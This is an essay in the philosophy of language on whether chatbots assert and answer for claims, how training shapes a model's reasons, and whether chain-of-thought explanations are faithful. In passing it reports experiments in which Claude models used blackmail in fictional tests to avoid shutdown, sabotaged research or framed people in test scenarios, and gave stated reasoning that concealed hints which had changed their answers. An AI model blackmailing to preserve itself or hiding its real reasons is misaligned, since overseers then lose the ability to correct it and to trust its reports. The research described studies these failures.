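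Which explanation the reader prefers matters more than they allow. Some philosophers argue that machines aren't moral agents because they don't have beliefs or intentions. Anyone who accepts the second step for that reason has already decided that the chatbot doesn't mean what it outputs, so the argument that it can't assert anything then begs the question.

Their own explanation avoids the circle, but it leaves a gap between the kind of responsibility in the second step and the kind in the first. The consensus is about *moral* responsibility, which involves blame, remorse and punishment. Jon owed Marta much less, only an answer to her challenge or a retraction of his claim. A six-year-old can do this. If she says that the rod is copper, Marta can ask how she knows, and the child can say that it's the colour of a penny and then give up the claim when she sees the scratch. Children become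 answerable for what they say long before they are fully responsible for the consequences, and nobody would blame this child if Marta had bought the rod on her word.

Sparrow and Flenady could reply that moral responsibility and answerability can't be so separate. People who make careless claims feel shame, lose the trust of others and sometimes lose their jobs, and a being to which none of this could happen would have nothing to lose by what it said. That may be right, but it is an argument about answerability, which the consensus on moral responsibility doesn't supply. Someone like Marchettoni, who thinks that a system answers for its claims by defending and withdrawing them, can accept the whole consensus and still reject the claim that machines can't assert.

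### Testimony and argument

The last step is a separate matter, since an output might give people reasons even if no one has asserted it. Suppose a castaway notices that a certain bird calls an hour before every storm. When he hears it, he has a reason to take in his washing, though nobody has vouched for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady can say that he vouches for it himself, and they do say that a person who has watched a machine's outputs over time may form beliefs based on them, at her own responsibility. But then "vouching" only means drawing a conclusion from evidence, as people do with footprints and fossils. A machine's output can be evidence in the same way without anyone else vouching for it.

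On one view, testimony differs from this. When Ruth tells Paul that the train stops in Basel, she invites him to take her word for it. If she was only guessing, she has let him down, and he can tell her so. Philosophers who stress this think that a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe her partly by taking responsibility for what she says. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Hume, think that testimony is evidence like any other, and that its strength depends only on how reliable Ruth has been. If they are right, a reliable chatbot could do just as well as a person.

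An argument doesn't depend on anyone's word. If Ruth shows Paul that the train left at nine and takes two hours to reach Basel, he can work out for himself that it arrives at eleven. The premises support that conclusion whether Ruth worked it out too, is repeating what a stranger told her, or is trying to win a bet. They would still support it if Paul had found them in an unsigned note.

Most real arguments rest partly on testimony. Take the chatbot's advice that Paul should have the last tablet:

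- Paul has Ruth's own word that she takes a blood thinner.
- He may have only the chatbot's output for the claim that aspirin would add to her risk of bleeding, unless he reads the packet.
- He can see for himself that, if both are true, Ruth's risk counts against giving her the tablet.

Paul depends on the chatbot only for the point about aspirin, and he could check the packet instead. So Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is too strong if it covers arguments. They might say that a string of characters isn't an argument until Paul reads it as one, and that in accepting it he commits himself to each step. He does, but he would also commit himself by accepting the same argument from Ruth.

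Responsibility still matters, however, when people can't check everything. A reader who skips to the result of a thousand-page proof is taking somebody's word for the rest. Even a short argument can mislead by what it leaves out. The advice about aspirin could be correct at every step and still be bad advice if Paul has a stomach ulcer and the chatbot never asked. If Ruth is honest, her argument implies that she has mentioned everything important she knows. A reader who assumes the same of a chatbot is treating its argument partly as testimony.

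Anyone who passes on a language model's advice also has to be able to defend it. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between a justification and an excuse. If Paul tells Ruth that the ferry leaves at 18:40 when it leaves at 18:10, "the chatbot said so" may excuse him, but it doesn't justify his claim. To do that, he would have to give her a reason to think the chatbot gets ferry times right.

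### Following a norm and merely conforming to one

Several writers say that language models do not participate in norms, which they consider more basic than responsibility. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes *norm conformance*, doing what a norm requires, from *norm participation*, which includes treating the norm as a reason that one can give, ask for and dispute. Suppose someone glimpses a large and hungry tabby cat and cries "There is a tiger." A captioning program might make the same mistake, but the person can explain that the animal had stripes, accept that it was a cat, or argue about what ought to count as a tiger.

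Schlangen argues that even a highly accurate system would still need to do this, because many words have no single correct norm to be accurate about. Gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duty, although botanists class them as fruits. People settle such questions by arguing about how to use the words, so accuracy can't replace taking part in the argument.

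Schlangen was writing about systems such as GPT-3. He thought a program would go some way towards using language meaningfully if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to correction. Current chatbots can write an argument about what to call a weed. On his view that looks like partial progress, though the program still couldn't suffer the consequences of being wrong.

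Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, rejects such degrees for current systems. He holds that models only conform to the patterns of good inference. In his view, they respond to statistical norms about which words occur together, and responding better to those norms brings them no closer to responding to the norms of inference.

This argument seems too quick. "Statistical" describes how developers train a model, by rewarding accurate predictions. It doesn't settle what the model becomes sensitive to, just as describing a child's learning as a series of changes in her synapses doesn't settle what she becomes sensitive to. Sambrotta also can't say that a true rule-follower must consult the rule at each step, since he agrees with Wittgenstein and Brandom that she would then need a second rule for applying the first, and so on without end. For Brandom,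 the difference between following a rule and conforming to it lies in a social practice in which people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. We can't determine from the mathematics of a model's training whether it could have a place in that practice.

Sambrotta also has to explain why people talk to chatbots as though they made claims. He calls the outputs *degenerate speech acts*, which have the form of assertions but without anyone undertaking the commitments that go with them. He is sympathetic to the idea that users are playing make-believe when they treat the outputs as the words of an agent. That may be true of someone who chats with a fictional companion, but Paul wasn't pretending when he arranged his evening around the ferry time or when he complained about it.

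Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that models lack a position rather than an ability. When a person exchanges messages with a model, he says, only the person judges whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for what follows, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. In his account, making the model more capable doesn't change this, but it does make people more likely to forget it.

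The claim about correctness is the hardest to accept. If Jon types in the rod's size and weight and the chatbot replies that the rod can't be copper, the weight is a reason against his claim even if he ignores the reply. Fenoglio can say that the chatbot hasn't *challenged* Jon until somebody treats its reply as a challenge, but whether the rod is too light to be copper doesn't depend on Jon.

Fenoglio also makes clear that no test of a model's behaviour could show that it meets his standard. To have a commitment, he says, a participant must occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and it must bear the consequences. Evidence that models can monitor their own internal states is therefore not relevant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place. If they could, whether models can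 make commitments depends partly on what people decide to do.

### Children

Adults seem to treat children as speakers before the children have earned that status. Schlangen cites a 1986 study by Roberta Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by infants aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair, with an adult working out what the child was trying to say. A parent who says "Yes, a *dog*" when the child has said "Da!" is treating the sound as an attempt at a word. By Brandom's standard, the child doesn't yet mean "dog", because she doesn't know what follows from calling something a dog. But she might never become a speaker if adults waited until she knew this before treating her as one.

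Could people admit chatbots in the same way? Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggest that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, as early learners of a language do. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks children are partly sensitive to inferential norms and models aren't sensitive to them at all. But a model that withdraws "it isn't aluminium" after learning that a rod is only plated shows at least as much sensitivity to the consequences of a claim as the two-year-old who says there is a fire but stays where she is.

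The better objection is that parents let a child make commitments before she can answer for them because they expect her to stop needing help, and they ask more of her each year. At two she may cry "Fire!" without running, but at ten she will be in trouble for it. Corrections also have a lasting effect on what she says. A chatbot's millionth user gives it the same latitude as its first, and a correction usually lasts no longer than the conversation.

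Generous treatment isn't enough. Some owners talk to their parrots for thirty years without the parrots ever learning to defend a claim. In Brandom's chess example, someone is a good player only if good players recognise him as one and he recognises their authority to judge him. The example of children shows that recognition may come before the ability, but the ability still has to follow.

### Sanctions, memory and operators

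If answerability is something that people could give to a system, developers may already have begun. Arai and Tsugawa propose that when human raters mark down a response, this is a sanction in Brandom's sense. Developers often use the raters' comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to give the preferred of two responses a higher score. The penalty on the reward model is

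penalty = −log σ(*score of preferred response* − *score of other response*)

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the penalty is about 0.69, and if the preferred response scores three points higher, it falls to about 0.05. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores.

This process can teach a model to avoid false claims, if raters notice them. But a rater who prefers one response to another hasn't asked the model for its grounds, and both responses may be false. The adjustment also works whether or not the model registers any criticism, which makes it less like a rebuke. A correction during a conversation is a better candidate for a sanction, because its effect depends on its content. When Marta types that the rod is too light, the model has to connect that with its earlier claims to revise the right ones.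 To meet Rousse's objection, it would also have to resist corrections that are wrong.

Memory would remove another obstacle. Developers could give a system a lasting record of its claims, the grounds for each, and the other claims that depend on it. When somebody refuted a claim, the system could withdraw it along with whatever rested on it, and notify the people who had relied on it. Schlangen mentions an early step in this direction, a 2021 program that stored "beliefs" taken from a language model and tracked corrections to them. Such a record would make it much easier to hold a system to its claims. But when a spreadsheet similarly updates every total that depends on a corrected cell, nobody says it has taken back a claim.

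The most practical arrangement is for an organisation to answer for the system. If a ferry company's chatbot tells Paul his ticket is valid on the late boat, the company ought to let him board, just as if a clerk had told him. Schlangen thinks organisations that deploy such systems will have to take on their "commitments", since the systems can't. Paul then has somebody to complain to, but it is the company that is answerable, not the chatbot. The chatbot speaks for the company as a press officer would, but a press officer can also be held responsible for her own lies.

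Even this is harder to arrange for a general-purpose chatbot, which may write about ferries, tax and chest pain within a minute. Sambrotta doubts that such a chatbot usually speaks on behalf of any identifiable principal. A developer can't check each answer, and Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people to claims they never made and couldn't have verified. They don't require the person vouching for a machine to understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of good judgement has watched it work reliably over time. But the person vouching has to consider how the machine is used as well as how accurate it is. If police rely on a program to decide whom to arrest in a neighbourhood they have long over-policed, showing that its predictions are reliable doesn't justify the arrests.

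A company has no face and can't blush, yet people still hold it to its promises. This looks like a counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady's explanation of why machines can't be responsible. They can answer that a company consists of people who can feel remorse, and that if it didn't, holding it responsible would be an empty formality.

Suppose the ferry company tests that answer by giving its agent a permanent record of what it has told passengers and a fund for compensating anyone it has misled. If the agent makes too many mistakes, the company reduces the fund and limits what the agent may promise. When Paul complains, the agent checks the record. It then either shows him that he misread the message or withdraws the claim, compensates him and warns the other passengers who received the wrong time. The company would expect little more of a junior clerk. On Brandom's account, commitments depend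 on the standing that participants give one another, so the agent might have a modest claim to have made one. On Sparrow and Flenady's account, it would have no such claim, because the clerk minds when her employer stops trusting her and the agent, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't mind when its fund is reduced.

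## What a model takes from training on human argument

Even if a language model has no standing of its own, it may have acquired something from people who did. The writers of its training text made claims, answered objections and took things back, and the model learned from billions of their sentences. But its reasons may not be public just because theirs were.

On the thin thesis, that other people can understand and assess a reason, the claim that a model inherits reasons from human argument is true but unexciting, because a dictionary of quotations inherits them in the same sense. The claim is more interesting if it means that the model has inherited the *force* of those reasons, so that it now gives weight to what the writers counted as reasons. Whether the model has inherited that force depends on what training rewards.

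### What prediction rewards

Over the whole corpus, the penalties that pretraining reduces add up to

total penalty = −Σ log *p*(next token | preceding text)

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total is smallest when the model gives the highest probability it can to the whole corpus exactly as people wrote it.

Suppose a town plans to close its market square to cars, and the local paper prints 1,000 letters about it. Half contain the sentence "The council should adopt the plan", and half contain "The council should reject the plan". After the words "The council should", the model has to divide its probability between the two verbs. If it gives *p* to "adopt" and the rest to "reject", its average penalty at this point is

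−½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when *p* is one half. If the model gives "adopt" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 on half the letters and 2.30 on the others, and the average rises to 1.20. The objective therefore penalises the model for favouring either side, however good that side's case is. If 700 of the letters had opposed the plan, the best probability for "reject" would have been 0.7, whether or not the 700 were right.

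The start of a letter can change the best prediction. Suppose 100 of the letters begin "I have run a shoe shop on the square for thirty years", and 90 of those oppose the plan. For these letters the best probability for "reject" is 0.9, and the average penalty falls to about 0.33. So the model predicts better if it learns who tends to argue for what and what people on each side say next, including their bad arguments. If 200 of the 500 opponents claim, wrongly, that fire engines won't be able to enter the square, the model should give that claim a probability of 0.4 in an opposing letter.

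Truth does have some effect on the penalty. If the fire chief writes that the plan exempts his engines, a model that has learned about the exemption will predict his letter better. But it must also predict the next opponent, who hasn't read that letter. By the end of training, the model can write as the shopkeeper, a cyclist or the fire chief, and the training objective doesn't make it hold any of their positions.

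### Which side the model takes

When Paul asks a chatbot built on this model whether the council should adopt the plan, its answer depends largely on post-training. In one common method, developers reward the answers that raters prefer and penalise the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. The best compromise between the two has a simple form:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(*r*/β)

Here *r* is the extra reward for recommending the plan, and β sets how heavily the developers penalise movement. Training on the letters left the old odds even. If *r* is three times β, the new odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the plan. If the raters prefer rejection by the same margin, the odds are about 20 to 1 against it, although the corpus is the same. If the corpus had run nine to one against the plan, raters who liked the plan would still have shifted the odds to about two to one in its favour.

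Developers can also reward an answer that hardly any of the letter writers would have given. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It says that Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions. Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults. If Claude sets out both sides of Paul's question and takes neither, the balance doesn't come from the corpus, because people who write to newspapers about parking are seldom neutral.

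Pretraining may still determine how a model behaves in situations that post-training doesn't cover, though. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests to stop engineers from shutting them down. Nearly all the relevant safety training had used ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted through software tools. The researchers think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when they gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. We would expect this result if the model first learned to write many characters and then learned to favour Claude.

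Post-training can also change more than developers intend. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers 66 values that developers want models to have, and examines how fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) a model to follow one of them changes its behaviour on the others. Predictions of these changes were significantly better when based on the model's internal activity while it applied the values than when based on written descriptions of the values. The values are therefore connected somewhat differently inside a model than a reader of the descriptions would expect.

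### Social practice or written residue

Defenders of the inheritance claim can reply that the letters contain more than opinions. In *From LLM to LDM*, Lakel (2025) proposes calling the systems "Large Discourse Models" and argues against the view that they are "stochastic parrots", which handle the forms of language without any access to meaning. Lakel grants that they don't understand as people with bodies do, but he thinks the parrot view misdescribes the corpus. Billions of documents by people with particular places in society preserve a social practice, including who may say what, in which genre and on what authority. He concludes that "the imitation, if it is one, is not shallow", because a model that reproduces all this does more than recombine words.

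The shopkeeper's letter supports his view. She mentions her thirty years on the square because they give her a standing in the dispute that a visitor lacks. A model that mentions those years in the first sentence has learned something about how people get others to listen to them.

But Lakel also says that three things shape any document: the world its writer perceived, the writer's mind and body, and the social rules about what people can say. He holds that models work only with the social rules, and reach the world and the body through documents. This concession matters a great deal for reasons for action. The shopkeeper opposes the plan because she may lose her living, whereas the model has learned how people write when they face that loss.

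In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to assess their attempts at persuasion. People are lenient with their own arguments and strict with everyone else's, so reasoning works best when people who disagree test each other's arguments. Chuma and colleagues infer that writing is an unrepresentative sample of thought, because people write down their justifications, but the inferences involved in recognising a face or sensing that a proof is wrong leave almost no text. A model therefore learns the "written residue" of justification without the evaluation that disciplines it. They think training on human approval makes this worse, because the model then tends to argue for its user's side instead of challenging it.

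They offer this as a conjecture. Two of the four work for a company that makes the kind of memory hardware they recommend as part of the remedy. The conjecture seems to underrate the corpus, which also contains the fire chief's correction, along with referees' reports, cross-examinations and retractions. A model learns from these written evaluations too, and can write a hostile review of almost any argument on request.

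Training a model to predict arguments does not penalize it for losing one. If the shopkeeper repeats the story about fire engines after the chief has corrected it, she will look foolish, so she probably won't. The training objective rewards the model for dropping the story only if the letter writers dropped it. Lakel is right that the model has learned the moves people make in argument, including criticism. But it has learned to predict those moves without being bound by them, which is a serious defect for the interesting form of the inheritance claim.

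*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* draws on Sellars and the Hungarian philosopher Kristóf Nyíri to argue that conversations between chatbots and their users connect a model to social practice, so we needn't search its inner layers for that connection. Chatbot and user share responsibility for meaning, and what matters is whether their dialogue can clear up misunderstandings. On this view, what the model took from its training hardly matters, because Paul gives the chatbot's words a use when he asks about the square and acts on the answer. That may be enough for the words to have a meaning, but it doesn't show that anything Paul says counts as a reason *for the chatbot*.

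### Methods as well as arguments

A model might also learn ways of reasoning from the corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for the documents that most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, the same document often had a similar influence on many answers of the same type, and the most influential documents tended to demonstrate a method in formulae or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general strategy drawn from many such demonstrations rather than looking up answers.

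This finding is good evidence that a model learns more from its corpus than quotations. But the problems were mathematical, so a correct method gives everyone the same result. The town has no such method for weighing the shopkeeper's livelihood against the cyclist's safety, and the finding doesn't show that a model could extract one from their letters.

Some of a model's reasoning ability may not come from human argument. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract sequences generated by algorithms, and then on language, code or mathematics. The early training helped the models learn the later material. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that specific types of such data improve specific algorithmic skills. These sequences were never used as reasons in an argument, so if they can improve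 a model's reasoning, skill at reasoning does not prove that the model inherited it from people who reasoned with one another.

### Training on reasons

Developers can also deliberately put reasons into the training text and test whether this achieves more than showing the model what to do. Kutasov and colleagues ran such a test with Claude Sonnet 4. Their scenarios gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

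They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, selected because the assistant resisted the temptation. They then made new transcripts using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, again kept only those in which it behaved well, and deleted the instructions before training. Finally, they tried training it on conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

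| Further training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant behaves well and explains why | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant behaves well in every transcript that resembles the test, with or without an explanation, so the difference must come from what else it writes. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. The explanations were addressed to the user, and the model's chain of thought was switched off, so these were ordinary stated reasons.

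The most surprising result is that the model, in learning what to advise other people to do, also learned what to do itself. This resembles universality, since the model applied to its own case what it had learned to recommend to users. Much depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

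Reasons in training data may help a model by picking out the feature of a case that matters, even if the model doesn't find them convincing. Suppose a new receptionist watches a colleague turn away a parcel. She might conclude that the office doesn't accept parcels, or that it doesn't accept large ones. If he adds that this one was for the firm next door, she knows what to do with the next parcel, even if she thinks the rule is silly. Training a model on the same good behaviour with irrelevant reasons of the same length could help test this. If that model did just as well, the content of the reasons would not be what helped.

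*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the view that training on the reason for a behaviour can make the behaviour generalise better than training on examples alone. However, it reports that models trained by other researchers on documents about a behavioural specification had lost some of their capabilities, perhaps because a different model had written the documents.

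What a model has learned about a behaviour can also stay hidden until further training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of training prepared a model to link two behaviours, but afterwards the model showed little or no sign of either. When the researchers trained it on one of them, for instance by giving it 1,000 questions and answers in which its favourite animal is the owl, the other appeared too. Without the first round, only the trained behaviour appeared.

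*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a more troubling case. Researchers trained a model on documents about a charter before its post-training, then gave it examples that left open whether it should follow the charter or a rival preference for what the paper calls the Coin choice. The charter documents made a difference of 34% after supervised training on these examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning, when the model reliably learned to prefer the Coin choice. In its written reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then made the Coin choice anyway. So a model can cite a relevant reason it learned earlier while its later training determines what it does.

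### Anthropic's reasons and Claude's agreement

Anthropic has made giving reasons a general policy. Its previous constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. In announcing the new one, Anthropic argues that models need to understand *why* the company wants them to behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* gives an example of what can go wrong without that understanding. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person.

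In the document, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning "rather than just dictating" to Claude. It hopes Claude will agree on reflection, because values that others merely impose are likely to be brittle. But it also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even if Claude rejects the reasons for this. These aims are compatible, just as a ferry captain can explain why passengers should wear life jackets and still insist that the unconvinced wear them. But if the training works as Anthropic intends, Claude will meet this requirement whether or not the reasons persuade it.

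Anthropic asks its models for their views on the constitution and says it wants to know if they disagree. According to an unofficial summary of one of the company's technical reports, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic showed several models the full text and asked 25 times whether they endorsed it. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, answered yes in its first sentence every time.

Claude's agreement with the reasons in its constitution is very weak evidence that they are good. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and on material made from it. If such training would have produced a yes to almost any constitution, then a yes is about as likely when the reasons are bad as when they are good, and 25 yeses are no better evidence than one. An objection would be more informative, because it would have come despite training toward agreement. A yes may not even show endorsement,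 since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not know whether its introspective reports are accurate.

People also tend to endorse what their parents taught them. Anthropic compares itself to a parent, but adds that it has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive. Marta's parents could not adjust her until she agreed with them, and she grew up meeting people who had been raised differently. Korsgaard's test, whether Marta endorses a principle on reflection, is useful only if reflection could have led her to reject the principle. If a developer trains a model to endorse a principle as well as to follow it, the model may pass the test whatever the principle is.

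An article in Lawfare, an online law and security publication, objects that nobody can know Claude's "character" the way they know a person's, because the models are opaque even to their developers. It adds that people would react differently to the same model if it were called "Vladimir". Opacity can't be the whole objection, since Marta can't see inside Jon's head either. But she has known him for years, and he didn't learn to describe his character from a document that somebody wrote for that purpose.

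### Reasoning that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds reasoning that the model did not copy from people. Developers give the model a problem whose answer software can check, let it write several attempts and reward the correct ones. In one common version, the quantity to minimise looks much like the one in pretraining:

−Σ *A* × log *p*(next token | preceding text)

But the model now generates the text itself, and *A* is the reward for an attempt minus the average reward for all the attempts at that problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 3/8, so each correct attempt has an *A* of 5/8 and each wrong one has −3/8. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, whether or not any person would have reasoned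 that way.

This partly provides the discipline that Chuma and colleagues find lacking in written argument, since a checker will reject a wrong arrival time however well the answer is written. But they point out that a checker tests only the result, while what the model has learned about which routes to try stays in its parameters, where no one can read it. Software also can't check whether the council should close the square.

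The reward depends only on the answer, so nothing in the formula keeps the model's working readable. If the word "vosk" starts to appear in its working on timetable puzzles and nobody knows what it means, the working is private in fact, as a page of someone else's shorthand may be.

The word "vosk" isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people could still learn what it means. Researchers could collect a thousand puzzles that use the word and find that it marks each point where a passenger has to change trains. They could insert it where there is no change and see whether the answer goes wrong. They could also give one copy's unfinished working to another copy and see whether the second copy continues correctly. The diarist's "S" allows no such tests, because only his own impression decides whether he has used it correctly.

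The researchers might instead find that "vosk" follows no pattern and that deleting it makes no difference. The word would then have no meaning at all, so it would be a mistake to say that the model means something by it that no one else can grasp. Meanwhile, Paul can't read the model's working, so it gives him no reason for changing at Basel that he can assess.

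## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons explain its answers

Suppose the model's working is in plain English, and Paul can follow every step from the timetable to the change at Basel. He can assess the reason, but he still can't tell whether it is why the model told him to change there. The colleague whose dinner invitation failed has the same problem, and he can only tell fewer sailing stories and ask again. Researchers are better placed because they can ask the same model the same question twice, changing one thing the second time, without the first exchange in its context.

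### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably one of its operative reasons. The researchers then read its chain of thought to see whether the hint is also one of its stated reasons.

Imagine 200 questions about railways, each with four options. In the second round, every question comes with a remark that a retired stationmaster favours a particular wrong answer, never the one the model gave before. The results might be:

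- In 140 cases the model keeps its first answer.
- In 10 cases it switches to an answer that the stationmaster didn't suggest.
- In 50 cases it switches to his answer, and in 20 of these its working gives his opinion as a ground.

The faithfulness rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The 140 cases where the model ignored the hint don't count, because there was no influence to disclose. The 10 switches to other wrong answers show how often the model changes its answer for no particular reason. Each question has two such answers, so about 5 of the 50 switches to the stationmaster's answer were probably chance as well. If the model never credits him in its working in those 5 cases, the rate among the switches he caused is 20 out of 45, or 44%.

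Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text that suggested a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted significantly while their reasoning made no reference to it. Those models came before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of the newer kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their headline results. When a hint had influenced the answer, the working of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate below 20%. Chen and colleagues themselves wrote that it was often that low, which is compatible with higher averages.)

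Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind, which only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, seldom changed an answer. For the other five, he measured acknowledgment in two ways:

| Kind of hint | What the model read | Acknowledged, according to a judge model | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
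|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

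The judge model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model together with a set of hints and a judge, not the model alone.

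The choice of judge matters a great deal for the professor hint, where the two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the same working. The keyword method starts by looking for phrases such as "the professor believes", while the judge model has to decide whether the reasoning *depended on* the hint. Suppose the working is "The professor favours C. Checking this against the formula, C is correct." It mentions the professor but gives the formula as the reason for the answer. Similarly, the dinner guest could have remarked on the sailing stories and then used the early train as her excuse, mentioning her operative reason without giving it as her reason. The judge's question is closer to what faithfulness means, but harder to answer consistently.

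By the judge's count, models acknowledged hints that appeal to an expert or to the model's own past least often, and hints that involve cheating most often. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models, like people, are more likely to mention a consideration that looks out of place.

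On a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out good reasons as well as embarrassing ones. To show suppression, he would need to find that the answers omitted the hint more often than they omitted other considerations from the working.

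All of these experiments plant something, such as a professor's opinion, and a critic might object that ordinary questions contain no such thing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness in standard tests, with no planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, say yes again when asked separately whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, and argue differently each time. A comparison of the rivers can't have produced these two answers. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

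### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave most of them out. People's explanations don't include everything either. Marta may say that she took her flat for the rent and the morning light, and leave out that a friend once admired the street.

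Researchers first ran the hint experiment on three small models, and by its standard at least 80% of the cases were unfaithful. They then put the same cases through other tests, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had contributed to it. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. So a chain of thought that leaves out the hint can still help produce the answer.

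They also separated two routes by which a hint could reach the answer. It might act directly, or it might change the working, which then changes the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The two effects are:

direct effect = *p*(hint, old working) − *p*(no hint, old working)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new working) − *p*(no hint, old working)

The "new working" is the working the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose *p* is 10% with no hint and the old working. If adding only the hint raises *p* to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If swapping in the new working without the hint raises *p* from 10% to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on every set of questions, even though the working never mentioned the professor.

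This result shows that the working isn't always made up after the model has settled on an answer. But the working can still leave out an influence that readers would want to know about. Suppose Jon's brother owns a restaurant, so Jon reads only its good reviews. They convince him, and he recommends the place because of them, so his stated reason is operative. Marta would still want to know about the brother, because that connection explains why Jon read only the good reviews. Similarly, a hint can lead the model to write a one-sided case and then base its answer on that case.

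Zaman and Srivastava have another argument, which is weaker. If the working leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, they reason, then more attempts should produce some working that mentions it. They had each model answer each question 128 times. With the professor hint, one model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. But suppose that 10 of 100 explanations mention a hint. The chance that 16 of them, picked at random, include at least one mention is

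1 − C(90, 16) / C(100, 16) ≈ 0.84

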